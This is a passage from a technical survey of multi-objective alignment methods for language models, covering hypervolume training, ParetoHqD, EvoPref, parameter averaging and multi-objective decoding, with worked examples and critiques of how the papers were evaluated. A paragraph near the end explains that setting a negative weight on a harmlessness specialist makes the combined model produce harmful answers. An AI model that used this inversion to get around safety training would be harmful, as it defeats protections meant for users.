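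0.24 + 0.28 + 0.30 − 0.12 − 0.18 − 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.44

HaM maximizes this sum with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. At each step, HaM estimates the scores from a mini-batch of examples and updates all the policies together.

Training the policies together matters because each policy's scores affect how much hypervolume the others can add by improving. If a policy at (0.8, 0.3) is alone, raising its second score by a small amount ε adds a strip of area 0.8ε, while raising its first score by ε adds only 0.3ε. Maximizing hypervolume therefore pushes the policy strongly towards the second objective. A second policy at (0.4, 0.7) would already cover half of the 0.8ε strip, so raising the first policy's second score would add only 0.4ε. The push towards the second objective is then half as strong, and the first policy can stay more specialized in the first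 objective.

Each step of HaM is thus a step on a weighted sum. But each policy has its own weights (0.3 and 0.4 for the first policy in this example), and they change whenever any policy changes.

### One transformer with several heads

In HaM, Mukherjee and colleagues train K policies that share one transformer with one LoRA correction, and each policy has its own output head. The transformer, which makes up most of a language model, converts the text so far into a list of numbers. The much smaller head converts those numbers into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word).

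The main advantage of this design is that it saves computation during training. All the policies learn from the same responses, so the shared transformer processes each response once and the heads reuse the result. With five separate LoRA corrections, it would have to process each response five times. The advantage mostly disappears when people use the policies, because two policies soon write different words and the transformer then has to process each text separately. Memory alone would not justify the design, since separate LoRA corrections can also share a frozen transformer and can be much smaller than full output heads. The LoRA correction in *Panacea* has about 20 million parameters, while a full head has about 205 million if it maps 4,096 numbers to 50,000 tokens.

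Sharing also limits how much the policies can differ. A head can use only the information that the transformer provides, and the LoRA correction receives the sum of all the policies' gradients. If the most helpful policy and the most harmless one need different changes to the transformer, they conflict there as objectives do in a single policy. Other methods can also use several heads on one model. Shen, Xia and colleagues, in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, combine them with a version of DPO and let users control the balance of objectives at inference time.

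### The cost of computing hypervolume

Mukherjee and colleagues give HaM's computational complexity as O(JKn + JK2^K), where n is the number of examples. The first term comes from computing the log-likelihoods, which requires a log-probability from each of K policies and a reward on each of J objectives for every example. The second comes from inclusion–exclusion, because K policies form 2^K − 1 non-empty groups.

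Five policies form 31 groups and eight form 255, so at these sizes the second term is negligible compared with the computation needed to run a transformer. Twenty policies would form more than a million groups, and HaM would have to go through all of them at every training step.

With two objectives, however, nobody needs to go through the groups at all. Sorting the three example policies by their first score divides the area into three vertical strips:

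0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.28 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.44

Deist and colleagues used an algorithm of this type, whose running time after sorting is proportional to the number of solutions. The exponential term therefore comes from the formula HaM uses, and computing hypervolume with two objectives does not require it.

More objectives make the exact calculation harder. Zhang and Golovin (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, report that the best known algorithm takes time on the order of K^(J/2), and that the problem is #P-hard, which makes a fast exact method for any number of objectives very unlikely. They also prove that random sampling can estimate the answer. With two objectives, their formula is

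hypervolume = (π/4) · average over directions λ of [ max_k min( v_k1/λ₁, v_k2/λ₂ ) ]²

Geometrically, we can draw a line from the reference point in a random direction and measure how far it goes before it leaves the area that the policies cover. Within one policy's rectangle, the line leaves through whichever side it reaches first, which explains the minimum. The rectangle that contains the most of the line determines the distance, which explains the maximum. Averaging the squared distances and multiplying by π/4 gives the area.

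For the pair at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7), lines at 15, 45 and 75 degrees have squared distances of 0.686, 0.320 and 0.525. Their average times π/4 is 0.401, close to the true 0.40. Evenly spaced lines happen to work well here, and three random ones would usually do worse. Each direction requires one division per policy and objective, so doubling the number of policies doubles the computation. Mukherjee and colleagues propose this estimate for handling more policies but did not implement it.

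### Earlier hypervolume training

Deist and colleagues had already trained sets of neural networks this way in 2021, on much smaller problems than language modeling, and published a conference version, *Multi-objective learning using HV maximization*, in 2023. At each training step, they weight each of a network's losses by how much the hypervolume would change if that loss changed slightly, which is the same calculation as the strips in the earlier example.

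One test by Deist and colleagues shows when hypervolume training is worth the trouble. Five networks received a number x, and each had to predict both cos x and sin x with a single output, which generally can't match both. The researchers compared hypervolume training with training on fixed loss weights for three pairs of losses. The table gives the median area left uncovered over 25 runs, out of a largest conceivable hypervolume of 400. Some of this area lies beyond the Pareto front, where no method can reach it.

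| Losses | Fixed weights | Hypervolume training |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error for both | 0.407 | 0.418 |
| Squared error and absolute error | 0.709 | 0.621 |
| Squared error and squared error divided by 100 | 0.014 | 0.005 |

When both losses had the same form, the fixed weights happened to spread the networks well and did slightly better than hypervolume training. With unequal losses, fixed weights drove the networks towards the ends of the front, while hypervolume training kept them spread out. Rewards from different reward models usually have different scales and distributions, so training language models is probably closer to the cases with unequal losses.

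Other researchers have used hypervolume without training a fixed set of policies. *Hypervolume Maximization* (2023) uses it to train a neural network that represents the entire Pareto set. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to adjust the reward weights while a language model learns by reinforcement learning.

### What the theory guarantees

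Mukherjee and colleagues note that hypervolume is monotone, meaning that adding a policy never reduces it, and submodular, meaning that a new policy adds no more to a set than to any of its subsets. For instance, a policy at (0.6, 0.5) adds 0.30 to an empty set but only 0.04 to the pair.

These properties would help a developer who already had a hundred policies and wanted to offer five. If the developer repeatedly picked the policy that added the most hypervolume, a classic theorem guarantees that the five chosen would cover at least 63% of the largest hypervolume that any five could. HaM instead adjusts the parameters of all its policies by gradient ascent, and the scores depend on those parameters in complicated ways, so the theorem doesn't apply. HaM can get stuck at a local optimum, just as the training of a single policy can.

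Gradient ascent can also fail to improve a policy that is worse than another on both objectives. Suppose a third policy is at (0.5, 0.2), inside the rectangle of the policy at (0.8, 0.3). Moving it slightly in any direction doesn't change the total area, so its gradient is zero and its head gets no signal to improve. Changes to the shared transformer or noise in a mini-batch might still let it improve.

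Deist and colleagues prevent this by sorting the networks into ranked groups, a step that HaM's formula lacks. The first group contains the networks that no other network dominates, the second contains those that only members of the first dominate, and so on. Their method then maximizes the hypervolume of each group separately. The policy at (0.5, 0.2) would be alone in the second group, where any improvement adds area, so it could improve until it joined the first.

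Averaging over prompts can also hide how a policy behaves on individual prompts. HaM computes each score over the whole dataset, so a policy that is very helpful on half the prompts and very harmless on the rest can have the same scores as one that balances the two every time. Deist and colleagues show that the same thing happens with their networks for some shapes of front, so they maximize the average of the hypervolumes for individual samples. With this method, a network may favor one loss on one sample and another loss on the next. They consider this a minor drawback where people judge each output directly, as with edited photographs. It would matter more to someone who picks a policy once and expects it to stay cautious, so HaM's averages are probably the better choice for a language model.

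Mukherjee and colleagues' proof about mini-batches also offers less assurance than it may seem to. If every reward times its log-probability lies between −L and 0, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the estimated hypervolume is at most

(JKL/z) · √( log(JK/δ) / (2B) )

where B is the batch size and z is at least L. Mukherjee and colleagues used batches of 8. For two objectives, five policies, z = L and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 5.8. A hypervolume can never exceed 1, so this rules nothing out. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take about 26,500 examples in each batch. The real error is surely far smaller, because the bound adds up the worst cases for all ten scores, but the proof can't establish that.

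Mini-batches also bias the hypervolume estimate, which the bound doesn't address. Suppose half the mini-batches give a policy scores of (0.4, 0.4) and the other half (0.8, 0.8). Its true scores are (0.6, 0.6), with an area of 0.36, but the average of the areas from the mini-batches is (0.16 + 0.64)/2 = 0.40. As a result, even the average of many mini-batch gradients can point in a slightly wrong direction. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

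### What each policy learns

A more basic limitation comes from the reward-weighted log-likelihood itself. Consider a single prompt, and suppose that a policy can give any probabilities to the responses. Let p_data(y) be the frequency of response y in the dataset. The policy should then maximize

L_j = Σ_y p_data(y) · r_j(y) · log p(y)

Let R be the average reward of the responses in the data, and define q(y) = p_data(y) r_j(y) / R. These values sum to one, so q is itself a possible policy. Substituting it gives

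L_j = −R · [ KL(q ‖ p) + H(q) ]

where H(q), the entropy of q, doesn't depend on p. As in the derivation for RLHF, the best policy is the one that makes the KL divergence zero, which is

p(y) ∝ p_data(y) · r_j(y)

This policy multiplies each response's frequency in the data by its reward. Relative to its frequency, a response with a reward of 1 becomes twice as likely as one with a reward of 0.5, and a response loses all its probability only if its reward is zero. RLHF instead multiplies by an exponential of the reward, which puts nearly all the probability on the best response when the penalty β is small.

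The three answers to the tax prompt show how large the difference can be. Each makes up a third of the data, and the rewards are the same as before. The RLHF columns assume β = 0.1 and a starting model that assigns all three answers equal probability.

| Answer | Helpfulness only, reweighted data | Helpfulness only, RLHF | Equal weights, reweighted data | Equal weights, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
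| Evade taxes | 59% | 95% | 29% | 11% |
| Move abroad | 0% | under 0.01% | 29% | 11% |
| Claim every legal deduction | 41% | 5% | 41% | 79% |

The policy with equal weights averages 0.58 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, barely more than the 0.57 in the data. A policy that always recommended legal deductions would score 0.7 on both.

Maximizing hypervolume doesn't remove this limitation. At a maximum, and leaving ties aside, each policy that no other dominates satisfies

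p_k(y) ∝ p_data(y) · [ a_k1 r₁(y) + a_k2 r₂(y) ]

where a_k1 and a_k2 are its own hypervolume weights. For a single prompt, every such policy is therefore a mixture of the helpfulness-only policy and the harmlessness-only policy. In the tax example, their average rewards all lie on a straight line from (0.88, 0.29) to (0.29, 0.88), and the point (0.7, 0.7) lies well beyond that line however many policies the developer trains. HaM measures area in scaled log-likelihoods, so a set can have the largest possible hypervolume on that scale while its reward vectors are far from the Pareto front.

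The result also depends on the zero point of each reward scale. Adding 1 to every helpfulness reward doesn't change the ranking of the answers, and it has no effect on RLHF because the constant cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. But it changes the reweighted policy for helpfulness from 59%, 0% and 41% to 43%, 21% and 36%. A developer using HaM would therefore have to choose the zero point of each reward model carefully.

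Real training differs from this ideal case. If the dataset contains only one response to each prompt, an unrestricted policy would repeat that response regardless of its reward. Rewards still matter in that case because a real model can't memorize everything, and highly rewarded examples have more influence on what it learns. Developers can also sample at a low temperature, which favors the most likely text and would make a policy choose the better answers more often than it was trained to.

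Neither of these lets a policy discover good responses of a kind the dataset lacks, since p_data is zero for any response outside the dataset. In some experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues therefore have the model write new responses, and they add those with a high reward on at least one objective to the training data.

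## What the trained sets of policies achieved

Mukherjee and colleagues tested HaM on OPT-350m and OPT-6.7B, two models from 2022 that are small and weak by 2026 standards. The experiments can therefore show how HaM compares with other methods on the same model, but not how well it would work on a current one.

Offline fine-tuning trained five heads on 5,000 random prompts with existing responses. For OPT-350m, an online version also twice added 500 prompts with the model's own high-scoring responses and then trained again.

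Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with Rewards-in-Context (RiC) and SCA. RiC is a single model whose prompt includes the desired scores. SCA trains a separate model for each weight vector on a weighted sum of the same reward-weighted log-likelihoods that HaM uses. They left out MODPO and multi-objective RLHF because RiC had already outperformed both.

### HaM against its baselines

In these experiments, one method dominates another if, for every point on the second method's front, some point on the first method's front dominates it. The table lists the baselines that HaM dominated.

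| Objectives | OPT-350m, offline | OPT-6.7B, offline | OPT-350m, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Both | SCA | Neither |
| Harmlessness, humor | Both | Both | Both |
| Faithfulness, few hallucinations | RiC | RiC | SCA |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness, humor | Both | Neither | Both |

HaM won 16 of the 24 comparisons, and Mukherjee and colleagues report none in which a baseline dominated it. HaM won seven of eight comparisons on OPT-350m with offline training, but only four of eight on OPT-6.7B, where it dominated both baselines only for harmlessness and humor. Two model sizes are too few to establish whether HaM's advantage keeps shrinking as models get larger.

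With three objectives, HaM dominated RiC and SCA in two settings with half as many policies, since HaM has five by default and RiC and SCA each used ten weight vectors. But when Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores of all the points on each front, HaM was only slightly better than SCA or about equal to it.

Dominance also doesn't measure the size of a win, since one front can dominate another by a tiny margin. Hypervolume, which HaM maximizes, would measure the gap, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports it for any method. There are no repeated runs either, so readers can't tell how many of the 16 wins would hold with a different random seed.

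The wins over SCA are harder to explain than the wins over RiC. In the ideal case from the previous section, each HaM policy is one that SCA would train for some weight vector, so in the tax example neither set could dominate the other. HaM's advantage must therefore come from something outside the ideal case. The shared transformer learns from all five policies at once, which may help. HaM also trains a full output head for each policy as well as the LoRA correction, and the paper describes no such heads for the baselines. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test a version with the same five heads but fixed weights, which would have shown how much the hypervolume objective contributes.

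### What a point on HaM's front stands for

The way Mukherjee and colleagues drew HaM's fronts is a more serious problem. They grouped 200 prompts into clusters and ran every policy on every cluster. Each point in their plots, including those on the fronts, is the reward vector of one policy on one cluster. They don't give the number of clusters. With ten clusters, five policies would produce 50 points, each based on about 20 prompts.

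A front of this kind can appear even when there is no choice to make. One example has three policies and two clusters of prompts, one about medicines and one about computer security. Each pair of numbers gives helpfulness, then harmlessness.

| Policy | Medicines | Computer security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.55, 0.55) |
| F | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
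| G | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) |

Policy E answers questions about medicines too freely and refuses most questions about computer security. On its own, it would produce a front with two widely separated points. Nobody could choose between those points, because the topic of the question determines which one a user gets, so someone who wants cautious answers about medicines can't get them from policy E.

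Policy G is better than policy E on both objectives on average, but the plot wouldn't show this, since (0.8, 0.8) doesn't dominate (0.9, 0.2). The plot would be even more misleading for F and G. G dominates F on average by a wide margin, but F's front in the plot is the single point (0.9, 0.9), which dominates G's only point. The plot omits the cluster on which F fails because its point lies behind the front. A method can therefore come out ahead in the plot by doing very well on its easiest cluster.

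The protocol used the same clusters for every method, so it doesn't obviously favor HaM. But a win in the first table means only that HaM's best combinations of policy and cluster beat its competitor's best combinations. Plotting each policy's average over all 200 prompts would have given five points per method, each representing a policy that someone could actually choose.

Mukherjee and colleagues also plot a separate front for each of HaM's five heads. Each head is a single policy with only one reward vector, so its front can come only from differences between clusters. These plots are still the better evidence that HaM offers a choice. The heads' fronts cover different trade-offs, and because the heads all answered the same prompts, that difference comes from the heads.

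In another test on OPT-350m, they varied the number of policies. More policies gave slightly better fronts, and the front from eight policies clearly dominated the front from four. Some of this improvement comes simply from having more points, because eight policies put twice as many on the plot as four and have more chances to produce a high one.

Sample answers from pairs of heads show how the choice of head affects the text. When a user asked about something dangerous, one head tended to go along with the question, while the other avoided it or said that it couldn't help. When a user wanted to contact a celebrity, one head offered to help and the other first asked the user for personal details. The summaries differed in accuracy. For a Reddit post by someone who had known a partner for two years but had been in a relationship with him for only a month, one head wrote that they had been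 together for two years. The other mentioned the writer's insecurities, which were the subject of the post. Many of the answers ramble or miss the question, as one would expect from OPT models. Mukherjee and colleagues don't explain how they selected the examples.

### Fine-tuning one model per direction

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also produces a finished set of policies, but it starts with a grid of weight vectors and fine-tunes one model for each. Its main idea is about how to choose each model's training examples.

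A weighted sum is a poor way to select training responses. With equal weights, responses that score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) both get 0.6, so the training set could mix reckless answers with overcautious ones, and the model would learn from both. ParetoHqD instead turns the weight vector into a direction. If every reward runs from 0 to 1, the ideal response scores (1, 1). For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the method draws a line from (1, 1) through (0.8, 0.2). Responses on this line fall four times as far short of the ideal on the second objective as on the first. For equal weights, the line is the diagonal, and both responses from the earlier example are far from it.

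The method then builds a small training set for each direction:

1. Reward models score every response in the dataset.
2. The method sorts the examples into ranked layers, as Deist and colleagues do with their networks, and collects layers from the top until it has enough. With eleven directions, enough means 550 examples.
3. For each direction, it picks the 100 collected examples closest to the line and fine-tunes a copy of Llama-2 7B on them.
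4. Because a model can easily memorize 100 examples, there is a second stage. The models for the two extremes and the middle write responses to 10,000 prompts, and each of the eleven models trains on the 50 best-matching results.

The sorting in step 2 compares responses to different prompts, so an example can reach the top layer because its prompt was easy. HaM's clusters have a similar problem. The final evaluation avoids favoring easy prompts because each point is one model's average score over the whole test set.

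Gu and colleagues compared ParetoHqD with five other methods. The table gives the helpfulness and harmlessness results for all of these methods except one that combines models as they generate text. Rewarded soups averages the parameters of models that were each trained on one objective. A response counts as collapsed if it repeats a short phrase more than three times or has fewer than five words.

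| Method | Weight vectors | Collapsed responses | GPU hours | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | 5 | 35.39% | 2,272.84 | 0.3777 |
| Rewarded soups | 11 | 31.29% | 923.68 | 0.3605 |
| MODPO | 5 | 13.99% | 514.19 | 0.5074 |
| RiC | 11 | 41.88% | 132.47 | 0.6325 |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 7.03% | 55.87 | 0.7526 |

ParetoHqD did best in every column. The comparison is slightly unfair to the two methods with five weight vectors, because more points cover more area. If the true front were a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), five evenly spaced points would cover an area of 0.375 and eleven would cover 0.45, a fifth more. Adding a fifth to MODPO's hypervolume gives about 0.61, still well below ParetoHqD's 0.75, so the number of points probably doesn't explain the result.

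The compute requirements are less certain. Multi-objective RLHF took about 455 GPU hours per policy here, whereas Lee and colleagues needed about nine on a model of similar size. The relative compute of different methods evidently depends a lot on how researchers run the baselines. ParetoHqD itself needs little compute in any case. Most of its 56 hours went into generating the new responses, which doesn't take longer as the number of directions grows. Fine-tuning eleven models took about 9.2 hours, so each additional model takes less than an hour.

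The column on collapsed responses shows that 42% of RiC's responses were repetitive or nearly empty, yet RiC had the second-highest hypervolume. The reward models evidently failed to penalize faults that any human reader would notice. MODPO had a lower hypervolume, but its responses collapsed a third as often. HaM's higher reward scores than RiC's therefore don't establish that its answers are better than MODPO's.

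Nearly all of the reduction in collapses came from fine-tuning on a few good examples. In a follow-up test by Gu and colleagues, the collapse rate was 35.74% after fine-tuning on the whole dataset, 6.74% with 100 examples selected by weighted sum, and 6.11% with 100 selected by direction. These results point to a different cause from the one Gu and colleagues give, which is that weighted sums teach a model conflicting patterns. Selecting by direction made more difference to the spread of the policies, since selection by weighted sum left gaps in the front.

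Every direction needs its own fine-tuned model, and Gu and colleagues concede that a large set of these models is unmanageable.

### Evolving an archive of adapters

Storage matters much less if the policies differ only in small LoRA corrections, called adapters. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) produces a far larger set this way, without computing gradients. Its evolutionary algorithm starts with 32 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, initialized with small random numbers, and improves them over 50 generations.

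In each generation, all 32 adapters answer the same 256 prompts and receive scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The selection rule NSGA-II then picks the parents of the next generation. It favors adapters that few others dominate and, when adapters tie on this, those whose scores are far from the others'. Each child is a copy of a parent with random noise added. In 30% of cases, the method also averages the parent adapter's two thin matrices with those of a second parent.

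The second parent comes from an archive, which the developer receives at the end. The archive divides the space of scores into a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 cells and keeps at most one adapter per cell. A new adapter enters if its cell is empty or if it dominates the adapter already there. Over 30 runs, the final archives held 187 adapters on average. With typical settings for this model, an adapter has about seven million parameters, so all 187 would take up less than a fifth as much space as the model.

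The archive can include adapters that don't belong in a Pareto set, because the published procedure compares a new adapter only with the one already in its cell. An adapter that scores 0.75 on all three objectives can therefore stay in the archive alongside one in another cell that scores 0.85 on all three. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the 187 adapters would remain after removing those that another adapter dominates.

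The main result concerns coverage, the share of 50 prompt clusters on which accuracy exceeds 60%. ORPO, which appears in the table, is related to DPO but needs no reference model. MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA are older evolutionary algorithms. MOEA/D spreads out its solutions using 32 weight vectors, and SMS-EMOA keeps the solutions that add the most hypervolume. In this experiment, a response counts as collapsed if it closely follows the same template as others.

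| Method | Result | Coverage | Collapsed responses | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One model | 67.1% | 23.3% | none given |
| ORPO | One model | 70.0% | 20.6% | none given |
| MOEA/D | Set | 76.9% | 15.5% | 0.80 |
| SMS-EMOA | Set | 78.2% | 14.1% | 0.82 |
| EvoPref | Set | 82.5% | 11.0% | 0.84 |

Guo and colleagues emphasize the improvement over ORPO, but they are comparing a large archive with a single model. They don't explain how they combine the adapters when they compute coverage. If a cluster counts as covered whenever any adapter passes, an archive gets 187 attempts and ORPO gets one. A random variant of their method reached 68.8%, more than DPO, so having many candidates may account for much of the difference.

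The comparison with SMS-EMOA is fairer. It is also the closest one here to a test of HaM's objective, since SMS-EMOA and HaM are both designed to maximize hypervolume. SMS-EMOA came within 0.02 of EvoPref's hypervolume with only 32 adapters. Without its archive, EvoPref fell to a hypervolume of 0.79 and a coverage of 71.2%, both below SMS-EMOA's. EvoPref's lead over hypervolume selection therefore seems to come from keeping more solutions.

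There are other reasons for caution. Evolution made only 1,600 random attempts (50 generations of 32) to improve about seven million numbers, so it is surprising that the result matches gradient training at all. The gains in quality over ORPO were small, with 75.5% accuracy against 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of how well a model's judgements match human preferences. The starting model had already been through instruction training, and the results don't include its scores, so readers can't tell how far either evolution or gradient training moved it. Selection also used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of honesty, and the final evaluation included those questions among its 817.

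The archives contained adapters with different trade-offs. Some scored above 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.76 for harmlessness, while others scored above 0.95 for harmlessness and 0.72 for helpfulness. Helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.67 across the archive. Honesty had a weaker negative correlation with helpfulness (−0.31) and a slight positive correlation with harmlessness (0.18).

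### Choosing from a finished set

A set of policies is useful only if somebody can pick a good one from it. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, describe the standard procedure, in which a utility function turns each policy's reward vector into a single number and the policy with the highest number is chosen. They consider training many policies inefficient for large models, although ParetoHqD takes less than an hour per additional policy, which weakens that objection.

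A weighted sum is one such utility function, but it requires weights, and Agnihotri and colleagues observed that users seldom state them. Choosing a policy after training still has an advantage, because a person who dislikes the selected policy can change the weights and see a different one without new training.

A person can also choose a policy without weights by comparing what each step along the front gains and loses. In the four-policy example, moving from policy D to policy B gains 0.4 in helpfulness and loses 0.2 in harmlessness. Moving from B to A gains only 0.2 in helpfulness and loses 0.3 in harmlessness, so the person may well stop at B.

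But a harmlessness score of 0.6 means little to most people, so they would probably want to read some answers. Choosing reliably this way can take many prompts. Suppose someone would prefer policy B's answer to policy A's on 60% of prompts. If they compare answers to nine prompts and choose the policy whose answer they prefer more often, they will choose policy A about 27% of the time. With 99 prompts, the chance of this mistake falls to about 2%, but few users would read 198 answers before they start using an assistant. Comparing five policies would require even more reading, and comparing 187 would be impractical.

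Guo and colleagues sort their archives into adapters that favor helpfulness (34%), adapters that favor safety (28%) and balanced ones (38%), but the safety group alone would still contain about 52 adapters. A developer could first narrow the choice by selecting a handful of adapters that together cover the most hypervolume, as described earlier. People could then look through that smaller set, and there would be fewer policies to test before release. Guo and colleagues warn that evolution might find harmful adapters and say developers should inspect the archive before deploying any of it.

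In these experiments, only Guo and colleagues actually chose a policy from a finished set. From each archive, they took the adapter with the highest harmlessness that was still acceptably helpful. The chosen adapters gave safe responses to 93.8% of 500 adversarial prompts, compared with 91.2% for EvoPref's general result and 89.7% for ORPO. However, RewardBench accuracy fell from 75.5% to 74.8%. Choosing for harmlessness increased measured safety as intended, although the same safety classifier, Llama Guard, scored both the archive and the final test.

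However, researchers made this choice by a rule, after seeing all the scores. Users did not pick a policy in any of the three papers, so none tests the main argument for training a set, which is that people choose better once they can see the options. A fairly simple experiment could test this. One group of users would state weights in advance and receive the matching policy, while another would look at five policies and pick one. Each user would then compare answers to new prompts from their own policy and the other four, without knowing which was which. If users in the second group preferred their own policy more often than users in the first, seeing the options would have helped.

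## The case for one model that can be steered along the front

The trade-off a user wants can fall between two policies in a fixed set, however large the set is, and it can change within a day. The same person may want a strictly faithful assistant at work and a funny one in the evening. Supporters of a steerable model want the whole front available at the moment of use, without new training or a store of separate policies.

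In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can train a policy for every combination of weights, because priorities vary between users and over time. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) object to engineers fixing the trade-off before training, because the model then follows the preferences of the people who designed the study.

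*Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, offered modes such as "More Balanced" and "More Creative". A steerable model would replace these modes with a slider. Developers can build such a model by combining a few specialist models, by writing the trade-off into the prompt, or by letting the weights on the objectives set some of the model's parameters.

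### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rewarded soups starts with one specialist per objective, meaning a policy trained by RLHF on that objective's reward model alone. All the specialists start from the same model. For a weight vector w, the method averages their parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + w_mθ_m

The result is a single model of the usual size, so running it takes no more computation than running one specialist.

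It is surprising that averaging models' parameters works, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how it can fail. The attention layers of a transformer, which relate each word to the words before it, multiply two matrices together. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves their product unchanged, so the original and reversed models behave identically. But averaging the two models sets both matrices to zero, so the layer no longer works.

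Rame and colleagues rely on the shared starting point to avoid such cases, since fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little. They assume that the averaged model scores at least as well on each objective as the average of the specialists' scores. If two specialists score 0.9 and 0.3 for helpfulness, their equal mixture should score at least 0.6. This property, called linear mode connectivity, doesn't hold for networks trained from scratch. It is a modest requirement, because picking one of the two specialists at random for each prompt would also average 0.6. Rame and colleagues therefore add the stronger assumption that the averaged models cover the Pareto front. They support both assumptions with experiments and prove that both hold approximately in a simplified case where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters.

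Even with quadratic rewards, averaging can miss the front. Xie and colleagues show this with a model that has only two parameters, x and y, and these rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so rewarded soups with equal weights averages them to (2, 0). The best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6), which is closer to the second specialist in y because the second reward falls four times as steeply along y. The averaged model's rewards are −2 and −5, for a weighted sum of −3.5, against −2.6 for the best point. The averaged model is also behind the front, because the best point for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is higher on both rewards, at about −1.96 and −4.13.

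Bone Soups reduces this error by training each specialist on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, one specialist has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other has 0.4 and 0.6. Their best points are about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). The average of these points is (2, −0.58), and its weighted sum is within 0.001 of the best possible.

The specialists no longer stand for single objectives, so Bone Soups has to convert the user's weights into merging coefficients. If the specialists' weights are (b, 1 − b) and (1 − b, b), the first specialist's coefficient is

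λ₁ = (w₁ − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1)

and the second's is 1 − λ₁. With b = 0.6, a user who asks for weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets the first specialist unchanged. A user who puts all the weight on the first objective gets coefficients of 3 and −2, which extrapolates far beyond both specialists. In the example this gives about (1, 0.06), a long way from the true best point at (1, 1), which rewarded soups would hit exactly. Bone Soups therefore improves the middle of the front at the expense of its ends.

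A larger b makes the extrapolation milder. With b = 0.8, the coefficients for the same user are about 1.33 and −0.33. To choose b, Xie and colleagues train the specialists for a fifth of the usual steps at each of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and keep the value that gives the highest hypervolume. The choice matters because Lee and colleagues saw the front collapse for some values, especially 0.6.

### Multiplying the probabilities of specialists

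Multi-objective decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, leaves the specialists' parameters alone and combines their probabilities. Suppose that each specialist has reached the ideal RLHF policy for its own reward, πᵢ ∝ π_ref · exp(rᵢ/β), with the same starting model π_ref and the same penalty β. Raising each specialist's probability for a response to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

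π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ ∝ π_ref^(w₁ + w₂) · exp( (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / β )

The weights sum to one, so π_ref appears to the first power. The right-hand side is then the ideal policy for the weighted sum of rewards, up to a normalizing constant. A developer with perfect specialists could therefore get the policy for any weight vector without reward models or further training.

The tax example shows what the product does. The table assumes β = 0.1 and equal weights.

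| Answer | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Coin toss between them | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade taxes | 95% | under 0.01% | 48% | 11% |
| Move abroad | under 0.01% | 95% | 48% | 11% |
| Claim every legal deduction | 5% | 5% | 5% | 79% |

A coin toss between the two specialists nearly always produces one specialist's extreme answer. The product of their distributions favors legal deductions, the only answer that both specialists give a reasonable probability, and it matches the ideal policy from the earlier table.

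This calculation is exact only for whole responses. A real prompt has too many possible responses to list, so multi-objective decoding works one token at a time, computing the product for every possible next token and picking the token with the highest value. This ignores whether the specialists will give high probability to the same continuations after that token.

For instance, suppose every answer begins with "Claim" or "Consider", and both specialists give each opening a probability of 50%. After "Claim", both always recommend legal deductions. After "Consider", the helpfulness specialist recommends tax evasion 90% of the time and moving abroad 10% of the time, and the harmlessness specialist does the reverse. Taking the product token by token gives the two openings equal probability. Taking it over whole responses gives √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 for legal deductions and √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15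 for each of the other two recommendations, so "Claim" should have a probability of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may lower performance.

Real specialists also fall short of the ideal policy. Shi and colleagues prove that, for whole responses, the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the specialists' log-probabilities. Averaging parameters has no comparable guarantee. Shi and colleagues also prove that, with the usual KL penalty, sometimes no average of the specialists' parameters gives the best policy. The two methods give the same policy if the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, because averaging that layer's parameters also averages the log-probabilities, up to a constant.

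Multi-objective decoding runs every specialist at every token, but the specialists only have to share a vocabulary. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter general models. Weight averaging could not combine these models because they differ in size.

The same formula works with negative weights, which is a safety concern. When Shi and colleagues changed the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the average harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, while helpfulness hardly changed. The combined model also answered a question about how to set a house on fire. A specialist trained for harmlessness encodes which answers are harmful, so anyone who can set its weight below zero can use it to produce harmful answers. A developer who lets users adjust the weights would have to enforce limits on them.

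### Writing the trade-off into the prompt

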